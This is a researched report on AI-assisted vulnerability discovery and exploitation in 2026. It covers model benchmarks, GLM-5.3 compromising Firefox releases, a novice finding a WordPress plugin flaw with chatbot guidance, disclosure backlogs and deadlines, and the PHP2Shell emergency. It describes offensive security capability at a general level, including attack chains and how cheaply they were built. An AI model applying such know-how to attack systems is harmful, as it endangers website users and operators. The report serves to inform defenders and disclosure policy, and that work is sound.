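### Was Mythos Preview much better at finding flaws?

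The sceptics have a stronger case on discovery than on exploits. Fort had already shown that small, cheap models could recognise one of Anthropic's showcase flaws when he gave them the right function. In June his company, AISLE, claimed that its system beat Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Axios adds that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such a model. Unlike curl's maintainers, AISLE sells a competing product.

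Curl is a code library for transferring data over the internet, and one of the most thoroughly checked programs. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools on it before they got results from Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

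Epoch AI infers that earlier models were already very good at finding security flaws. That seems right for code like curl's, which people had repeatedly scanned with AI and whose maintainers act on the results. Most software hasn't had that attention. A model that finds almost nothing new in curl could still find many flaws in a neglected program, and so could earlier models.

Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of new high- and critical-severity CVEs was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But some of the increase must have come from people searching harder, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free model use to the effort. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the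 same flaws.

Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points comes closer to a fair comparison, because each model got the same number of runs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 crashes at the two lowest levels, and the newer Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that the big jump was in exploits.

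Better exploits also make discovery more useful, because a model that can demonstrate an attack wastes less of its users' time on false alarms. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its systems with Mythos Preview and rated 400 of them high or critical. It judged the model's rate of false alarms to be lower than that of human testers. When independent reviewers and Anthropic checked reports on open-source projects that the model had rated serious, they confirmed about 62% as serious. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks also noted that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

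People who used Mythos also mentioned its convenience. A source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that it found more than earlier models did, even with less careful instructions. That is a modest gain for an expert who already knows how to instruct a model, but it may determine whether a less experienced user finds anything at all.

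### GLM-5.3 brings the ability to anyone who can download it

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months. It took about three months, until the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.3 in August. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it outside the developer's control.

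GLM-5.3's most prominent score at launch was 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. That was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The higher score is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 was the better attacker, because models tested on CyberGym get a description of the flaw and only have to cause a crash. Epoch AI had also already concluded in June that the best models were close to the highest score the test allows.

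ExploitBench is more informative because a model must gain control of the target to succeed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview's earlier score of 21 flaws out of 41 was higher, but that count gave full credit for a flaw if just one of six trials succeeded.

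Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had argued against making such models generally available, so they had a motive to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But they also had a motive to make Anthropic's own model look better than a free one, and the scores hardly do that. Irregular, which is independent of both companies, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. However, the model that GLM-5.3 matches is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already replaced with Mythos 5 by August.

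Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, its public description of the model, that it kept the base model of the previous version, GLM-5.2, and changed only the later stages of training. Those changes more than doubled the scores on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai calls the ability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected, but Axios reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if practice at finding flaws also made the model better at exploiting them. Either way, a company that already has a good base model may not need a new one to reach this level.

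### GLM-5.3 against real browsers

The early Firefox test left out the sandbox and the rest of the browser. In the autumn, a team at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 against complete releases of Firefox with their protections in place (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They gave the model only what an outsider could have known on the day each version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had already published in its source code but not yet delivered to users.

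GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use the same access to steal saved passwords. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

After setup, each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. In total, the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic offline test environment and running preliminary tests. A criminal group would also have to do some of that work, but it could spread the cost over many victims.

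The published fixes were not enough to attack the most recent versions. Those attacks also needed a separate, previously undisclosed vulnerability to get past Firefox's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. That should make similar attacks harder.

The same team spent about another $100,000 on Google Chrome and failed. This shows that success against one browser doesn't automatically carry over to another. The team doesn't regard it as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Nobody in the experiment was trying to detect the attack.

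### A reporter finds a flaw in six hours

Ament and colleagues are specialists with a large budget. Greg Otto, a reporter at the news site CyberScoop, had no coding experience. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how he found a vulnerability in six hours with a laptop and two free AI models, one of them Google's Gemini Flash 3.8.

Otto first asked Gemini where a beginner should look. He wanted software that people used, but not something like Linux, which thousands of researchers already examine. Gemini suggested plugins for WordPress, a program that many websites run on, and especially plugins that handle files. He picked WPIDE, a plugin used by more than 40,000 sites that lets a site's administrator edit files and run code on the server.

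Otto then got instructions from the model on what to search for in the plugin's code, along with explanations of terms as they came up. One term referred to a token WordPress uses to check that a request came from the intended page. Otto writes that he followed unfamiliar terms "like directions on a map". The flaw he found would let an attacker use a logged-in administrator's browser to make changes the administrator never requested. An outside reviewer confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number.

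CyberScoop called the flaw critical, although Otto doubted that it would cause a major emergency. An attacker would still have to trick an administrator of each site, and the flaw is of a well-known type that is far easier to find than the OpenBSD flaw. But there are many plugins like WPIDE, and few specialists have time to read their code. Otto's experience suggests that anyone can now find such a flaw in an afternoon, so attackers' lack of skill no longer protects this kind of software.

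### When the design itself is weak

The flaws in all these tests were mistakes in particular programs, which a patch can fix. A weakness in the method a program follows is worse, because every program that follows the method correctly shares it.

A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Suppose, for example, that a researcher working with a model found an attack that halved the strength of a method for creating these signatures.

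Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of an attack. Reducing a method's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. The attack could still be too expensive for most attackers, but no standards body would accept such a loss in a new method.

The method's designers could withdraw it if nobody had deployed it yet, but if banks and browsers had already adopted it, their engineers would have to replace it in every program that used it and issue new keys to everyone who had signed anything with the old ones.

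## Why does fixing flaws take longer than finding them?

Most flaws need only a small change to one program, but several groups of people have to act before that change protects anyone. Anthropic has searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes how many flaws have reached each stage, so its figures show the delays in unusual detail.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

By 22 May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws in these projects, according to Anthropic. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 were real. They rated 1,094 of the real ones high or critical.

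| Stage on 22 May 2026 | Flaws | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | all severities |
| High or critical in the model's view | 6,202 | part of the 23,019 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | part of the 6,202 |
| Real | 1,587 | part of the 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | part of the 1,587 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | about 530 | a different set, with about 175 unchecked flaws |
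| Patched | 75 | part of the 530 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that are not among the 1,094 in the table. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, so about 175 of the 530 were flaws that only the model had rated. Anthropic also had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported, which brings the total to 1,357, or 263 more than the 1,094. The unchecked reports explain most of the difference. The rest are presumably flaws that the model had rated lower and a reviewer upgraded.

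Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had told them about, or 14%. Comparing the 75 patches with all 23,019 suspected flaws would be unfair because the maintainers had never heard of most of them.

That share was low partly because many maintainers were still early in their 90 days. Anthropic was probably also missing some patches, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But the company conceded that its reports were also adding work for people who already had too much. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can only include flaws that already have a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

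### What had changed by November

Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, and they did, but new reports outnumbered them. Its public dashboard counts flaws of every severity, so its totals can't be compared with the 75 serious ones. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the dashboard's May total as 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, with 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches.

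Over those 23 weeks, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The total number of reports grew by about 149 a week, and the number of patches by about 23.

These figures are rough. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms. It also removed many duplicates from the November count (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), but the May count may still have contained some. Maintainers may also have decided that some real flaws weren't worth fixing. Accounting for all of this could narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it.

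An even longer queue had formed before the flaws reached maintainers. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws, and outside firms had checked only 6,376 of them. About 28,000 had neither been checked by a firm nor sent straight to a maintainer. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". The firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, so most of those still waiting could be real. However, the firms check the most serious ones first, and the rest may be confirmed less often.

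### Where the time goes

A reviewer first reproduces the flaw on their own machine. They then check whether a newer version already fixes it, judge how serious it is and write a report. The maintainer often repeats much of this work, because few people will change important code on a stranger's word.

Writing a fix can be hard because it has to stop the attack without breaking normal use. Suppose a library for opening photos crashes when a file gives the wrong length for its contents. Rejecting every such file would stop the crash, but if a popular camera has been writing slightly wrong lengths for years, its owners could no longer open their photos. The maintainer has to find a change that still lets those photos open, then test it on many kinds of file. Some flaws are in a technical standard instead of one program, so the makers of many programs have to agree on a new rule. Anthropic accepts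 that such flaws can't always be fixed in 30 or 45 days.

A finished fix then waits for a release. Large software makers publish patches in batches on fixed dates so that customers can plan for them. Xiao and colleagues found that Mozilla's fixes for Firefox were typically publicly visible for 19 days before release.

The customer's work begins after the release. A hospital updating its laboratory computers has to know that the laboratory software will still work afterwards, so its technicians try the update on a few machines first, then find an hour when they can restart the others. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, so its total of 629 patches doesn't reflect this work.

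Many customers also run versions that are too old to patch. Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, runs a project called Athena that collects flaws found by AI. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), Chainguard reports more than 40,000 findings and more than 2,000 patches. It chose about 50 low-risk flaws for its first round of publication. The original projects had already fixed all 50 in their newest versions, sometimes years earlier, but nobody had requested a CVE number, so a scanner that looks for known flaws would not warn a company still running an old version. The projects usually won't repair the old version either, because they have since rewritten the code and want users to upgrade. Chainguard sells a product to companies with this problem, but its explanation is plausible.

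Some equipment can't be upgraded. If the maker of a hospital scanner or a pump controller has stopped issuing updates, the owner can only cut the machine off from the network or replace it. The owner may have to wait for next year's budget to buy a replacement.

Companies that repair their own code avoid several of these steps. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It credited much of that speed to customers working on their own code, without volunteer maintainers or a disclosure process. It gave no breakdown by severity, so the 2,100 may include many easy repairs. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the delay in open-source software comes from passing work between people who don't work for the same organisation.

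### A simple queue

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not data. A team starts with no backlog, receives 100 valid reports a week and fixes 40. After 12 weeks:

flaws waiting = (100 − 40) × 12 = 720

If the team handles reports in order of arrival, the next one waits behind 720 others, which take 18 weeks to clear at 40 a week. Each week that the queue grows adds a week and a half to the wait for a new report. Reports therefore start arriving too late to meet a 30-day deadline in the third week, and a 90-day deadline in the ninth.

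| Fixes per week | Waiting after 12 weeks | Wait for the next report |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 720 | 18 weeks |
| 60 | 480 | 8 weeks |
| 80 | 240 | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 0 | less than a week |

Doubling the pace from 40 to 80 fixes a week cuts the backlog to a third and the wait to a sixth. But a team that waits until week 12 to speed up, even to 120 fixes a week, shrinks the backlog by only 20 a week, so it needs another 36 weeks to clear the backlog of 720.

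A team that can't speed up can still choose what to fix first. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports are serious. If the team works in order of arrival, 144 of the 720 waiting flaws are serious. If it always fixes the serious ones first, none are left at the end of any week, and the 720 flaws still waiting are all minor.

Sorting takes time too. If it cuts the team's fixes from 40 a week to 30, the backlog reaches 840, but sorting is still worthwhile because no serious flaw is waiting. The method fails when more than 30 of every 100 reports are serious, or when the team gets the ratings wrong. It also leaves minor flaws open for months, and an attacker can sometimes combine several into a serious attack.

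### Maintainers with more reports than time

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who fit this work around a job. The OpenJS Foundation supports Node.js, a program that many web servers run on. It points out that such projects never promised anyone a response time, and it wants the companies that depend on the software to contribute staff and money, "not more pressure on volunteers".

Bad reports were slowing maintainers down before good ones arrived in bulk. Anyone can ask a chatbot for a security report, and the result will look professional whether or not the flaw exists. The post *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* describes a typical report as the length of a blog post, with more than five headings, and written as if the flaw were important enough to have its own website. Maintainers need longer to judge such a report, even if it is correct.

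Rewards add to the problem because, when a project pays for valid reports and writing one takes almost no effort, a person can submit dozens of guesses and hope that one pays. Curl, the data transfer library in which Mythos Preview found few flaws, has changed its reward scheme more than once, most recently in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Cutting rewards removes the reason to guess but may also drive away some good researchers. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for other organisations, prefers to filter out invalid reports before they reach maintainers. The Open Source Security Foundation is preparing templates and advice for projects that want to set their own rules.

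Filtering doesn't help much when the reports are good. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they could design patches. Anthropic's policy is now to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. The company also tries to include a suggested patch, which the maintainer still has to review.

Slower reporting protects maintainers from overload but leaves their users exposed to flaws that nobody is fixing. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, expects other researchers with AI tools to find many of the flaws on Anthropic's list before Anthropic reports them. It also worries about how many of them attackers will find first. VulnCheck hears the same complaints of overload from paid security teams at commercial software makers.

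### 100,000 CVEs and a database that fell behind

The same pressure shows in the number of publicly catalogued flaws, known as CVEs. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

Forecasters had expected far fewer vulnerabilities. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicted about 59,000 for 2026, with a plausible range of 30,000 to almost 118,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). In June it raised its forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026).

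The US National Vulnerability Database had recorded just over 45,000 flaws by late July, according to *Штучний інтелект удвічі прискорив пошук кібервразливостей у 2026 році* (Rizhok, 2026). If that count is comparable with VulnCheck's, most of the surge came later, and the monthly rate more than doubled between late July and mid-November.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the current flood of CVEs to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's CVEs, or about 0.5%. The rest came from many other researchers and companies, and nobody has a reliable count of how many used AI.

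Trend Micro (2026) found that the share of CVEs rated critical roughly halved as the total grew, so the number of critical CVEs has risen much less than the total, if at all. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, according to VulnCheck, so doubling the total also doubles the number exploited, to roughly 1,400 this year instead of 700.

Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) add severity scores and lists of affected products to the short CVE records in the National Vulnerability Database, so that companies can work out which of their machines need a patch. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to do this for every flaw. It now concentrates on the riskiest, such as those in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). NIST's Harold Booth said "our ability to keep up is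 just not there", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

AI is only partly responsible for this backlog. CVE submissions had already risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. In February 2024, NIST stopped paying the contractors who processed new records, and it then set a target of 6,200 flaws a month although it had never managed more than 5,000. Daily Security Review's *NIST Inspector General* (2026) gives these details from an official inspection and reports that the backlog grew from 13,000 in February 2024 to more than 27,000 in June 2026. The inspectors told NIST to set milestones for clearing it and to stop duplicating CISA's work, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*. Better management would help, but new CVEs averaged about 9,500 a month in 2026, nearly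 twice NIST's best monthly output.

Software makers' patch releases have grown too. In July, Oracle fixed almost 1,500 flaws, nearly five times as many as a year earlier, and Google fixed 433 in Chrome, up from 11, according to Rizhok. Microsoft fixed 642 that month. Its regular May release had fixed 137, not including 133 browser flaws that Rapid7 (2026) counted separately. Ullrich (2026) reported in *Apple Patches iOS and macOS* that Apple's 17 August update fixed 108 flaws.

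These releases show that large companies can repair flaws much faster than before. Microsoft combines 642 patches into a few updates, so customers don't have to install each one separately. But an update with more changes has more ways to break something, so customers have more reason to test it before installing it, even though waiting has become more dangerous.

### Does a 90-day deadline still make sense?

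Project Zero will adopt a 60-day deadline in February 2027. Google (2010) had already proposed 60 days for critical flaws, reasoning that after that time users were better off knowing enough to protect themselves, for example by switching off the vulnerable service. Google moved to 90 days in 2015.

The main argument for going back to a shorter disclosure deadline is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. Attackers with similar tools could presumably do the same. Anthropic also sees different finders reporting the same flaw more often, but it has not published a rate. The duplicates it removed from its own dashboard are weaker evidence, because they suggest that its models tend to find the same flaws again, but not that attackers are looking in the same places.

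Some maintainers would go further and give up secrecy for flaws found with AI. In an April discussion among open-source developers, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaw, in which case fixing it in private would gain nothing. Coopersmith (2026) added in May that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that look up internet addresses seemed to agree. Working in the open also lets more people help write and test the fix.

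Small projects have the most to lose from this. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Holt (2026) pointed out that a model may be able to find a flaw in an obscure program even if nobody ever asks it to. Publishing the flaw at once would reveal it to attackers who weren't looking for it. Holt didn't expect 90 days before publication, "but a few would be nice". Stanley (2026) later summarised another objection, that searching with AI still takes time and money, and that somebody with enough of both could always have found any flaw. Stanley nevertheless continued to advise colleagues to avoid secrecy unless they needed it.

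Large software makers raised a different problem with Project Zero. If one finder sets a much shorter deadline than the others, engineers may fix that finder's flaws first and leave more serious ones waiting. In the queue example, that would undo the benefit of putting the most serious flaws first.

Project Zero's record up to 2019 suggests that makers fix flaws faster when they have a deadline. Of 1,927 reports under a policy that allowed 90 days plus a 14-day extension, makers fixed 1,629 within the 90 days and another 238 during the extension, while only 60 went public without a patch. The large number of fixes in those last two weeks suggests that makers were working to the deadline.

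That is a good reason to expect shorter deadlines to work for companies that can assign more engineers, but it gives little reason to expect the same for a volunteer who already has 18 weeks of reports waiting. Anthropic allows for this to some extent by offering extensions and agreeing on a pace, while Project Zero has dropped extensions to keep its new policy simple enough to automate. But Anthropic's 30 days begin only when it reports a flaw. If it holds a report back to spare a busy maintainer, the maintainer may meet every deadline while users remain exposed for much longer.

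## What happened in the PHP emergency of October 2026?

On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released patches for two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that most websites run on. The flaws, which security firms named PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. PHP's maintainers had worked on the repair in secret since August, but the news leaked a day before they were ready. Governments and companies took websites offline until they could install the patches, and within a week hackers had reportedly broken into a network linked to the US government.

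### What PHP does, and who looks after it

When a customer opens a product page in an online shop, a program on the shop's server looks up the price, checks whether the customer is logged in and puts the page together. Developers have written such programs in PHP since the 1990s. Wikipedia and WordPress blogs use it. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) puts PHP's share at roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. The survey behind the figure can't identify the language of every site, though some reports shortened this to 70% of all websites.

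VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). One address can serve many websites, so the figure is at best a count of machines, not websites.

In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, published a week before the emergency, Daubois (2026) described the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit funded by sponsors, pays the contractors. Since 1 July, the team had published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 other reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

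### Two memory flaws

Both flaws are in PHP itself, so a site was exposed even if its own code had no mistakes. The Hacker News gives both a severity of 9.2 out of 10.

The first, CVE-2026-109618, involves PHP's limit on how much memory a request may use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a request could hit the limit at a moment that left half-finished data behind. PHP later treated the data as complete and corrupted its own memory. An attacker who controlled how this happened could run commands on the server. The danger was greatest where PHP ran inside Apache, a common web server program, because a stranger's request could trigger the flaw before any of the site's own code ran. Researchers took full control in this set-up with the default settings. In the other main set-up, PHP-FPM, an attack also depended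 on what the site's own code did.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-109619, involves requests that share a process. A PHP process usually handles many visitors' requests one after another and should clear its memory between them. After a fatal error at the wrong point, the process could keep a reference to memory from an earlier request, and a later request could then use that memory. The person who reported the flaw used it to take control of one real application, a narrower demonstration than the one for the first flaw.

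PHP runs its memory management and error handling code on almost every request, so the flaws were serious and hard to repair. A small change to this code can slow down every PHP site or break old third-party extensions.

### A bug the maintainers had seen in 2024

In 2024, PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the issues it found, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem. The team considered how someone might exploit it but found no practical way, and gave priority to flaws with clear effects.

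Greig writes that officials took no action in 2024, but the PHP Foundation says the security team developed several competing fixes. Each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash servers or requiring changes to many extensions. The team made decisions by consensus, could not agree and was afraid of choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions.

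Waiting was a reasonable choice by the standards of 2024, because a bug that nobody can exploit should normally be fixed after one that somebody can. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Michael Leland of the security company Island, who says defenders have always relied on the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" for time to patch. That gap still existed when the PHP team first looked at the bug. The mistake was to leave the matter unsettled while models were getting much better at building exploits.

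Earlier in 2026 the Foundation worked with Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, to scan PHP with Claude Mythos, a strong model from Anthropic. Whatever the scan had found, the memory-limit problem did not become the Foundation's top priority until 11 August.

### Who found what

PHP had joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted security models. As part of the programme, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a way to run commands on a PHP server. It had the same root cause as the problem from 2024, and OpenAI reported that root cause on the same day. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

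Accounts differ somewhat on who found the flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif with finding one critical flaw using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz with independently finding both. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that OpenAI and Wiz verified what Calif had found. Greig also lists Trail of Bits among the finders, while the Foundation mentions only that Trail of Bits has been auditing PHP more recently. Calif credited another researcher with the original discovery and the exploit.

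The Foundation is the best source for the order of events because it worked with the people who received the reports. Its dates support the view that Calif, OpenAI and Wiz discovered the problem independently. Calif's and OpenAI's discoveries may have been less independent than they look, since Calif was using OpenAI's model and OpenAI presumably was too. That would help explain why two reports of a two-year-old problem arrived on the same day.

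The evidence that a model helped find the two flaws is stronger for one than for the other, although the headline of *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) credits AI with both discoveries. According to Scribner, Wiz said that AI helped researchers with the complex technical work of exploiting the flaws, but how much a model contributed to finding the second flaw is less clear.

A person had noticed the first flaw before any model did. The new contribution in August was a working attack. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers and that researchers with AI turned into exploits in two weeks. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that the big recent jump in ability was in exploits. It also suggests that other projects' lists of old bugs may include dangerous flaws that nobody could exploit at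 the time.

The sources also give different ages for the flaws. Tom's Hardware says two years, counting from when the maintainers first saw the problem. Scribner reports that the flaws went undetected for more than a decade, and Sabin reports that they existed for decades. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a report by a security firm that runs honeypots, lists every version from 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected. PHP 5.4 came out in 2012, so "more than a decade" is the safest description. "Decades" could still be right if the underlying mistakes predate 5.4.0.

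### Ten weeks of secrecy

The patch came 71 days after the first report. That would have met the traditional 90-day deadline but missed Project Zero's upcoming 60-day limit by 11 days and Anthropic's new 30-day limit for critical flaws by 41 days.

The PHP case is a good argument for allowing deadline extensions. A shorter deadline would probably not have produced a good patch sooner, because several people were already working on the repair full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. Publishing the details on day 60 would have left millions of servers exposed for 11 days without a patch. But somebody tried to exploit the flaws on day 67, so more weeks of secrecy would also have been dangerous.

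The plan was to publish the patches and the details together on 22 October. Companies that distribute PHP to their customers received the patches in advance so they could pass them on immediately. Cloudflare, Wiz and others helped prepare protections before the announcement. By then, many people must have known that something was wrong with PHP.

### The leak

The two CVE numbers began circulating online at around 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October. Greig's article, published on the 21st, dates the first rumours to "two days ago", but the Foundation counts two days back from the planned release on the 22nd, so both accounts probably describe the same afternoon.

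Calif then mistakenly published a video that showed its attack working against several targets and gave further details about the flaws. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation says they sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit. The Foundation followed several of these attempts through Tuesday evening and found none that worked.

The maintainers moved the release forward by a day but could not publish at once because the fix was still being packaged. In the meantime, website owners had few options. When somebody suggested that switching off one PHP feature might be enough, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard answered that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP", according to a post quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

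Early on Wednesday, Chainguard published copies of PHP that contained the fix, which gave its customers a few hours of protection. But as the Foundation complained, attackers could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for the release. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

The release depended on a few tired people. Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the Foundation in September, submitted the code changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, prepared installable packages. The patches came out at 13:40 UTC, according to a statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency reported in EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

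### An attempt four days before the patch

Amazon announced that MadPot, its network of decoy systems called honeypots, had recorded an attempt on 17 October to exploit PHP2Shell, four days before the patches and three days before the CVE numbers leaked. OffSeq's honeypots recorded their first suspicious request on the evening of 20 October.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | First known attempt, on an Amazon honeypot | Amazon, quoted by Tsai |
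| 20 October, about 15:00 | CVE numbers circulate online | The PHP Foundation |
| 20 October, 21:57 | First suspicious request on OffSeq's honeypots | OffSeq |
| 21 October, 13:40 | Patches released | EconoTimes |
| 21 October, 16:21 | OffSeq's honeypots record a second type of attack | OffSeq |
| 22 October | Original release date | The Hacker News |

OffSeq's first request came about seven hours after the CVE numbers began to circulate, so the leak could have prompted it. The second type of attack appeared less than three hours after the patches came out, about as expected if people were working from the published fix, although the leaked video may have given them a head start.

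The leak of 20 October can't explain Amazon's record. An attacker may have found the flaw independently, perhaps with their own model. Someone who already knew about the flaw may have passed it on. Or a researcher may have tested an exploit on the open internet and hit one of Amazon's decoys, in which case the attempt was harmless. The public evidence doesn't rule out any of these. The Foundation wrote that coordinated disclosure had worked well until 20 October, but it did so before Amazon published its finding, and that view now looks too generous.

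On the day of the patches, OpenAI said that "to our knowledge, frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did." Amazon's finding is consistent with that claim, because the first report reached PHP on 11 August, 67 days before the attempt that Amazon recorded on 17 October. But the claim covers only attackers who left a trace. Somebody with a secret way into most PHP servers would probably use it on a few valuable targets rather than across the internet, where it might hit a honeypot. Somebody outside the official effort might therefore have had the flaw by 17 October at the latest, and could have had it much earlier.

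OpenAI's claim also leaves out the PHP developer who noticed the first problem in 2024. It would be more accurate to say that researchers using AI are the first people known to have worked out how to exploit it. Even so, users were not protected in time. By 17 October someone had tried to use the flaws, and nobody outside the group with early access had a patch.

### Did the attacks work?

The attacks multiplied after the patches came out. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly afterwards. By 22 October there had been millions of attempts, according to Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that analysts saw large-scale exploitation.

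These reports are less alarming than they sound, because an attempt is only a request sent to a server. One person with a script can send it to every address on the internet in a short time. OffSeq's small network received suspicious requests from only nine addresses in its first 48 hours, and one address sent 269 of the requests. Millions of attempts could have come from a few hundred people, including some who were just checking whether servers were vulnerable.

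Honeypots are also poor evidence that an exploit works. OffSeq's decoys only imitate a PHP server, so no exploit could have worked on them. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, but that doesn't show that the same request would have taken over a real server.

Reports about real servers were much calmer. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, wrote on 23 October that criminals had had "limited success", even as Cloudflare's chief executive reported a huge rise in attempts. SC Media UK similarly headlined its report *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Sabin quoted Wiz as saying that an exploit needed "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", which may have held back many attackers in the crucial first few days.

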